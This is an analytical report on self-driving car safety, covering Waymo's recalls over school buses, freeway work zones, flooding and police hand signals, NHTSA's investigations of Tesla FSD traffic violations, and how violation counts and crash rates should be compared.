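Less than six weeks earlier, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, had asked Waymo what role remote assistance played around stopped school buses, and under what criteria the car or an assistant could decide to proceed. The NTSB is also examining an incident that took place two days after the first and involved a bus on a special-needs route. As of its March account, it had not determined a probable cause for either incident.

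### Whether the school bus repair worked

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified took place after November 2025, when Waymo said that every affected car had the update, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also investigate what caused those later incidents.

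Waymo's cars were therefore still passing stopped school buses after the repair. This doesn't show that the repair had no effect, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and nearly a year had passed since. If the update had cut the rate of violations by three-quarters and the fleet had stayed the same size, two months at the old rate and about nine months of school at the new one would still put just over half of the incidents after the update. Waymo's fleet also grew during the year, which would raise that share.

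The causes of the later incidents matter more than the share. If cars are still driving off to avoid impeding a bus, the new ranking doesn't work as Waymo described. If most of the later incidents came from assistants' wrong answers, or from cars that never detected the bus's signals, the ranking may be sound and Waymo needs to repair something else.

Waymo's public replies have been general. When the company announced the recall in December 2025, 11 months before the query, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, wrote that "holding the highest safety standards means recognizing when our behavior should be better", and promised to keep analysing the cars' performance and making fixes. Claims Journal's report on the query includes no comment from Waymo. A later Reuters report repeats the company's claim that its cars have fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, but that claim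 isn't specific to school buses.

### Thirteen entries into freeway construction zones

Freeway roadworks led to a recall of 3,871 cars, the second that Waymo blamed on the ranking of hazards, though this time only in part. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of cars entering construction zones in April and May 2026. No collisions or injuries resulted, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

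Six of the entries happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise the signs closing the ramps and drove past them. Road crews had planned these closures, so up-to-date closure information might have kept the cars away even if they could not read the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its operational processes for learning of closures and responding to them.

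On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It doesn't name the other hazards or say how many of the seven entries had each cause.

The two causes can produce the same behaviour. If traffic ahead brakes sharply beside a row of cones, a car might move into the closed lane because it recognises the closure but ranks the braking traffic as the greater danger, or because it doesn't recognise the closure and the lane looks empty. Engineers would fix the first problem by changing a ranking or a penalty, and the second by improving perception or maps.

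Waymo's update improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight against other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, and improved its response to emergency vehicles there. Slowing down is sensible because it limits the harm if a car enters a zone, whatever the cause. Outside the software, Waymo improved its checks for planned roadworks and enabled remote assistants to do more when a car enters a construction zone.

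In the first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised better performance around construction zones but gave few details. It listed the specific changes in an amended version on 2 July. Waymo had already begun to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

### Eleven more entries and California's ban

Waymo's cars again entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

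The next day, a Waymo car met a rolling roadblock, in which police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. Hogan explains that the police use it to clear debris or to slow drivers down before they reach a crash. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the car tried to pass and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

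California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways that week. A spokesman called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active work zones. Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The company then stopped using freeways nationwide.

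The department removed freeways from the operational design domain rather than telling Waymo how a planner should treat cones. This restriction works whether the fault lies in a ranking, a map or a trained network, but it also rules out every freeway journey the cars would have handled well.

On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086 over the closed lanes. It covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Waymo described the circumstances as unusual and reported no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo was still working on a final remedy when Rivers wrote on 30 November, and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

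A failure to recognise closed lanes is the likelier cause of the autumn entries. The June update had already given construction zones more weight, but that can't help if the car doesn't recognise the lane as closed. Wilkins also quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Wilkins credits the phrase to the California department but links it to the recall filing, so the words may be Waymo's own. A priority failure is still possible. In its amended filing of 2 July, Waymo described the update as "more appropriately" prioritising construction zones, but other hazards may still have ranked above them.

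### Driving on into water

The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), any of the 3,791 recalled vehicles could do the same on higher-speed roads.

The car detected the danger but only slowed down when it should have stopped. Waymo doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, and most standing water is shallow enough to drive through. Engineers have to decide how likely it must be that the water is too deep before the car stops. This is hard because a lower threshold would keep more cars out of floods but also make more of them stop for puddles.

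Waymo's first response, on the day of the incident, was to leave that threshold alone and use weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This treats the failure as a problem of operating limits, although the underlying fault may have been one of priority. A car that meets unexpected water on a road still inside the limits could presumably make the same mistake.

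When NHTSA acknowledged the recall in May, it required Waymo to amend the filing with a description of the final remedy, which the company was still developing. A recall can therefore begin and cover every car before anyone has fixed the behaviour that caused it.

### An officer out of sight

Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerns junctions where a police officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal, a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers summarises the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November.

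From these accounts, the car seems to have understood the signal and then stopped acting on it when it could no longer see the officer. Temporal logic makes the difference easy to state. A faulty rule might be:

G( stop signal visible → stopped )

The car has to stay still only while it can see the signal, so a passing lorry is enough to release it. A better rule would be:

G( stop signal → (stopped U go signal) )

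Here the instruction stays in force until the officer waves the car on. These formulas are illustrations, since Waymo has not published its rule and may not have a written one. Uber's software had a similar weakness in 2018, when it discarded a pedestrian's past positions each time it changed her classification.

Under the second formula, the car waits for ever if the officer walks away without waving it on. Engineers need a further condition to release the car, such as the traffic lights working again or a remote assistant confirming that the officer has gone. Hogan lists other cases that a rule would have to cover. For example, the person waving a car through a red light may not be an officer, or an officer's diversion may lead the car onto a freeway that it is not allowed to use. Hogan expects companies to solve these cases one at a time as they meet them. That is probably realistic, but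 it means that companies will write some of the rules only after an incident.

Waymo told Gizmodo that the two November recalls were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". Updating a fleet within weeks is an advantage over human drivers, who can't all learn from one person's mistake. The closed-lane recall is a weaker example of this because it was Waymo's second in six months for much the same behaviour.

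### What is missing from the filings

The standard recall form has a space for describing the cause, which Waymo left blank in the school bus, flood and construction filings. It explained the cause in the school bus filing under the description of the defect, but for the flood it described only the behaviour. Waymo did not say in any of the three filings which parts of the software people wrote and which parts it trained. A word such as "prioritizing" could refer to an explicit ranking, to weights in a score, or to the tendency of a trained network.

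The filings don't mention Waymo's validation layer either, although that runtime check is meant to apply traffic law, including the requirement to stop for school buses. When the cars drove on in autumn 2025, the layer may have lacked the rule, contained the same exception for priority vehicles, or relied on the same mistaken judgement as the planner. Each would need a different repair, so it would be useful to know which applied to this layer, the best-known example of its kind.

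The filings also don't show how often the cars handled stopped school buses correctly. In its information request, NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered one, and without that number, a failure rate can't be calculated from the 12 citations. Waymo says its validation before the November update was successful, but it doesn't describe the scenes it used or the standard the cars had to meet.

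NHTSA asked for much of the missing material, including how the cars detect and classify stopped buses and every relevant design change since March 2020. For each incident, it asked for video alongside the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, with a brief explanation of the decision. If the video and predictions did not make the behaviour clear, Waymo had to add views of whatever else had influenced it. Such records could show that the system predicted that a bus would pull away, but if the predictor was a trained network, they might not show why.

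## Traffic violations and crash rates as measures of the result

Neither the reports of traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) nor Waymo's school bus citations show how often the cars obeyed the same rules. Crash rates are easier to measure, at least for Waymo, and look far more reassuring.

### Red lights and wrong-way driving

NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD on 7 October 2025. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), it covers about 2.88 million vehicles. The agency started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most concerned three kinds of violation:

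| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light, or failing to stay stopped at one | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some reports describe more than one behaviour, so the rows overlap. Four of the six red-light crashes caused injuries. In some of the six, the car appeared to stop completely and then drive on through the red light.

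Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action that NHTSA does not describe. A fault that recurs at one junction may come from the map or the position of the signals rather than from a general tendency to run red lights.

Because the driver remains responsible, NHTSA is concentrating on whether the car's unexpected manoeuvres leave drivers enough time to intervene.

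By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked Tesla for the software and map versions in use during each incident and the number of miles driven with FSD engaged. For each crash, it requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with the signals and signs the system had detected, any conflict with the map, the planned path and the warnings to the driver. Such a timeline could show whether the car mistook a red light for a green one or recognised the red light and drove on.

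Tesla needed several extensions to respond to NHTSA. In January 2026, it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). In March, NHTSA recorded that the last extension gave Tesla until 17 April to finish its account of the crashes. Tesla and NHTSA had also held a series of meetings, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). By early December, the investigation does not appear to have been upgraded or closed, or to have led to a recall.

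### Robotaxis in school zones

Tesla also runs robotaxis, which use an automated driving system rather than driver assistance. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records four reports, three of them videos from social media, and no crashes. On 9 October, the agency opened a review covering about 1,000 vehicles.

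This allegation is under review. NHTSA had not decided whether to grant the petition when Claims Journal published *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) on 13 October.

Tesla doesn't always consider exceeding the speed limit a mistake. In *Article 39*, its evidence for European approval, Tesla asks permission for the supervised system to exceed the detected limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic. The request doesn't cover American robotaxis, so it isn't evidence for the petition. But it means investigators need to know what speed Tesla intended before they can call speeding a software failure.

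### Sorting the reports by software version

To find out whether learning caused the violations, investigators would first have to separate Tesla's end-to-end software from its older, hand-written software. Tesla's own statements make the dividing lines fairly clear:

| FSD version | City streets | Motorways |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and earlier | Hand-written control code | Hand-written control code |
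| 12, before 12.5.6.1 | End-to-end | Hand-written control code |
| 12.5.6.1, in autumn 2024 | End-to-end | End-to-end |
| 13, from November 2024 | End-to-end | End-to-end |

According to the version 12 release notes, as reported in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, one network replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city streets. Tesla said in a post reproduced by Teslarati that it first released end-to-end motorway driving to about 50,000 customers. Tesla described version 13 as an upgrade to "every part of the end-to-end driving network", according to Not a Tesla App's *Update 2024.39.10 (FSD 13.2)* (2024).

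NHTSA's published summaries don't give the software version involved in each report. They use the labels "FSD (Beta)" and "FSD (Supervised)", which don't separate hand-written versions from end-to-end ones because Tesla called the first end-to-end release a beta too. Tesla's replies about tests and software changes may not help either. According to a March 2026 NHTSA memo, the company and the agency agreed to limit those replies to FSD (Supervised), which would presumably leave out the hand-written versions needed for comparison.

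Federal crash records are even less specific. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in New Jersey for which the record shows that either FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance, was on, but not which. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more deadly crashes with the same uncertainty and notes that the records are heavily redacted.

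Even if the reports were sorted by version, comparing versions would require the mileage for each. Tesla (2024) reported just over two billion FSD miles by the end of September 2024, more than half of them on version 12, so older versions accounted for about a billion at most. The total passed three billion by January 2025, according to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), and drivers added nearly two billion more that year. If few drivers stayed on the older versions, roughly four-fifths of all FSD miles by the end of 2025 were on versions with end-to-end city driving. Most reports would then come from those versions even if the older ones had as many violations per mile.

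Some evidence suggests that learning can cause violations. InsideEVs reported that when Elon Musk demonstrated version 12 of Tesla's driving software, the car slowed at a stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of human drivers in Tesla's data stopped completely. A network that copied those drivers would learn to roll through stop signs, which Tesla's recalled rolling-stop rule had also permitted.

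This explanation works less well for red lights, because most drivers stop at them. A car that runs one may have misread the signal, followed a faulty map or met a junction unlike those in its training data. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, describes a driver's report in August 2026 that version 14.3.7 had failed to stop at an active railway crossing. Here the version is known and came after the switch to end-to-end driving, but the cause is still unknown. The reports therefore do not show that learning caused the violations.

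### Waymo's injury crashes

Waymo's crash data is much more complete. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Over the full distance, that is about 182 crashes, compared with 1,023 expected at the human rate. These figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

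Exposure is the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened, measured here in miles. Dividing the number of crashes by exposure keeps a growing fleet from looking more dangerous just because it drives more.

The human figure is the benchmark. Waymo calculates it from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The choice of location matters a great deal:

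| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

If Waymo had compared its San Francisco cars with drivers in Phoenix, the reduction would have been 66% instead of 90%.

Waymo also raises the benchmark to account for crashes not reported to the police. It assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, whereas it must report all of its own. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall to about 2.56 and the reduction to 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary between cities, but no plausible correction would remove most of the difference between the human and Waymo rates.

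A confidence interval shows how much a measured rate could differ from the true one through chance. Waymo calculates 95% intervals with a standard method for counts of independent events. For 182 injury crashes, the interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.78 crashes per million miles, far below the human rate.

Serious injuries are rarer, so the intervals are wider. Waymo's percentages correspond to about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58. If the human rate is right, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. In Atlanta, Waymo shows a 100% reduction in such crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the same distance, and would have none about 15% of the time by chance.

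### Outside checks and criticism

Waymo researchers published the company's latest peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles and uses the same method as the newer data. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, they found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes. In the newer data, the improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. Waymo's totals don't separate crashes in which its car was hit from those in which its car did the hitting.

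The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research organisation, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The 68% figure covers only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

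This is the best outside support for Waymo's claim, but the results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. These figures are not directly comparable with Waymo's 90% and 84% because IIHS included crashes without injuries and covered an earlier period.

IIHS also had to discard duplicates, crashes with the automation switched off and incidents that were not really crashes. It then had to judge which of the remaining 736 a reasonable person would have reported, and settled on 22%. Its president said that the federal data was not good enough for continuous monitoring of a much larger fleet. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) adds that comparisons of crashes per mile are valid only if locations, road types and operating conditions match.

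Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles partly answers the point about old cars. It found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest vehicles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

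Nobody has a similar figure for drivers who are always sober and attentive, because nobody records how many miles they drive. The 82% reduction is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average drivers, but weaker evidence that they meet Britain's proposed standard of a careful and competent driver.

### Few crashes and many violations

A fleet can have an excellent crash record and still break the same rule every day, if the violation rarely causes an injury. Suppose a driverless fleet covers 10 million miles a month and has Waymo's injury crash rate. Apart from Waymo's rate, the numbers in this example are invented.

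1. The cars meet a stopped school bus once every 2,000 miles, or 5,000 times a month.
2. They illegally pass 1% of these buses, which makes 50 violations a month.
3. One violation in 1,000 injures someone, so this happens once every 20 months on average.
4. From all causes, the fleet has about 6.7 injury crashes a month, or 134 in 20 months.

Fixing the fault would prevent one of those 134 crashes. Chance alone could easily move the total by 20 in either direction, so the improvement would not be noticeable in the crash rate. Parents and police would still see 50 cars a month driving past children. Waymo's school bus incidents are compatible with its low injury rate for the same reason.

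Counting failures per encounter would reveal the problem much sooner. After one month, 50 failures in 5,000 encounters would put the failure rate between about 0.7% and 1.3%. Tesla publishes a similar measure for tests on fixed routes in six European cities. FSD passed 99.2% of the intersection tests, and Tesla reports no safety-critical events in any of the tests. A failed test isn't necessarily a traffic violation, but it too can be counted when no serious events have occurred.

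Violation counts can also exaggerate danger. Rolling through an empty junction at walking pace, crossing a solid line to pass a parked van when the road ahead is clear, and running a red light at 40 mph each count as one violation. A regulator needs violation rates to check whether a car obeys a particular rule, and crash rates to check how much harm the whole system does.

### Why Tesla and Waymo cannot settle the argument

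It is tempting to treat Tesla as the test of learning and Waymo as the test of rules. But the companies differ in too many other ways:

| | Tesla's FSD (Supervised) | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Who can prevent a crash | The software and a human driver | The software, sometimes with remote advice |
| Where the cars drive | Wherever owners use FSD, including motorways | Selected cities; human benchmark for surface streets only |
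| Main driving sensors | Eight cameras | Cameras, radar and lidar |
| How violations come to light | Mostly complaints to NHTSA | Citations, school bus cameras and Waymo's monitoring |
| Source of the published crash rate | Tesla's own vehicle data | Federal crash reports and published mileage |
| Driving software | End-to-end network | Learned components with a partly learned runtime check |

Driver supervision alone could account for a large difference in crash rates. Suppose Tesla's software made an error that would cause a major crash once every 100,000 miles, and drivers caught 98% of these errors. The cars would then have a major crash once every five million miles. Without supervision, they would have 50 times as many. These numbers are invented, but Tesla lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for its low collision rates.

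Tesla reports one major collision every 5.3 million miles with FSD engaged, against one every 660,000 miles for the average American driver, according to Electrek. The rate with FSD is 88% lower. When Tesla compares FSD with people driving its own cars with active safety features, the rate is 40% to 69% lower, depending on the type of road. This comparison is fairer, but drivers still choose when to use FSD, and Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust its fleet data for weather, traffic density or time of day.

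In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman calls Tesla's report "marketing puffery" and argues that its headline claims are unsound. One problem is that the American average includes many much older cars.

Even perfect data on the Waymo and Tesla fleets could not isolate the effect of how each company specifies behaviour. If Waymo's cars run fewer red lights than Tesla's, the reason could be the runtime check, the lidar, the maps or the training data.

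### What a fair comparison would need

Comparing companies' violation rates first requires knowing how many opportunities their cars had to break each rule. For red lights, each company would publish how many red lights its cars encountered, how many they ran and which software version was driving. The companies would also have to use the same definition of a violation and let an outsider check a sample of the recordings. NHTSA asked Tesla for miles driven and the software version in each incident, but not for the number of red lights its cars encountered.

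Comparing crash rates would require every company to publish unredacted crash records and its mileage by software version, road type, weather and time of day. Only Waymo now discloses its driverless mileage, according to IIHS. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. This method can show that a fleet has an unusually large share of one type of crash, but not whether the fleet is safe.

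For supervised cars, companies would also have to record every time a driver took over and estimate what would have happened if the driver had not. This is harder than counting crashes because the estimate depends on a simulation.

A company could isolate the effect of a written rule by putting two versions of its software in otherwise identical cars and assigning the cars to journeys at random. One version would have a runtime check for red lights, and the other would rely on training alone. Both versions would first need to pass the company's safety tests.

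Suppose one version runs one red light in 10,000 and the other runs one in 20,000. The company would need to test each version on about 470,000 red lights to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With 500 cars on each version and 100 red lights per car per day, that would take about ten days. Detecting a twofold difference in injury crashes with the same number of cars would take about 15 months, if the safer version matched Waymo's current rate and each car drove 150 miles a day.
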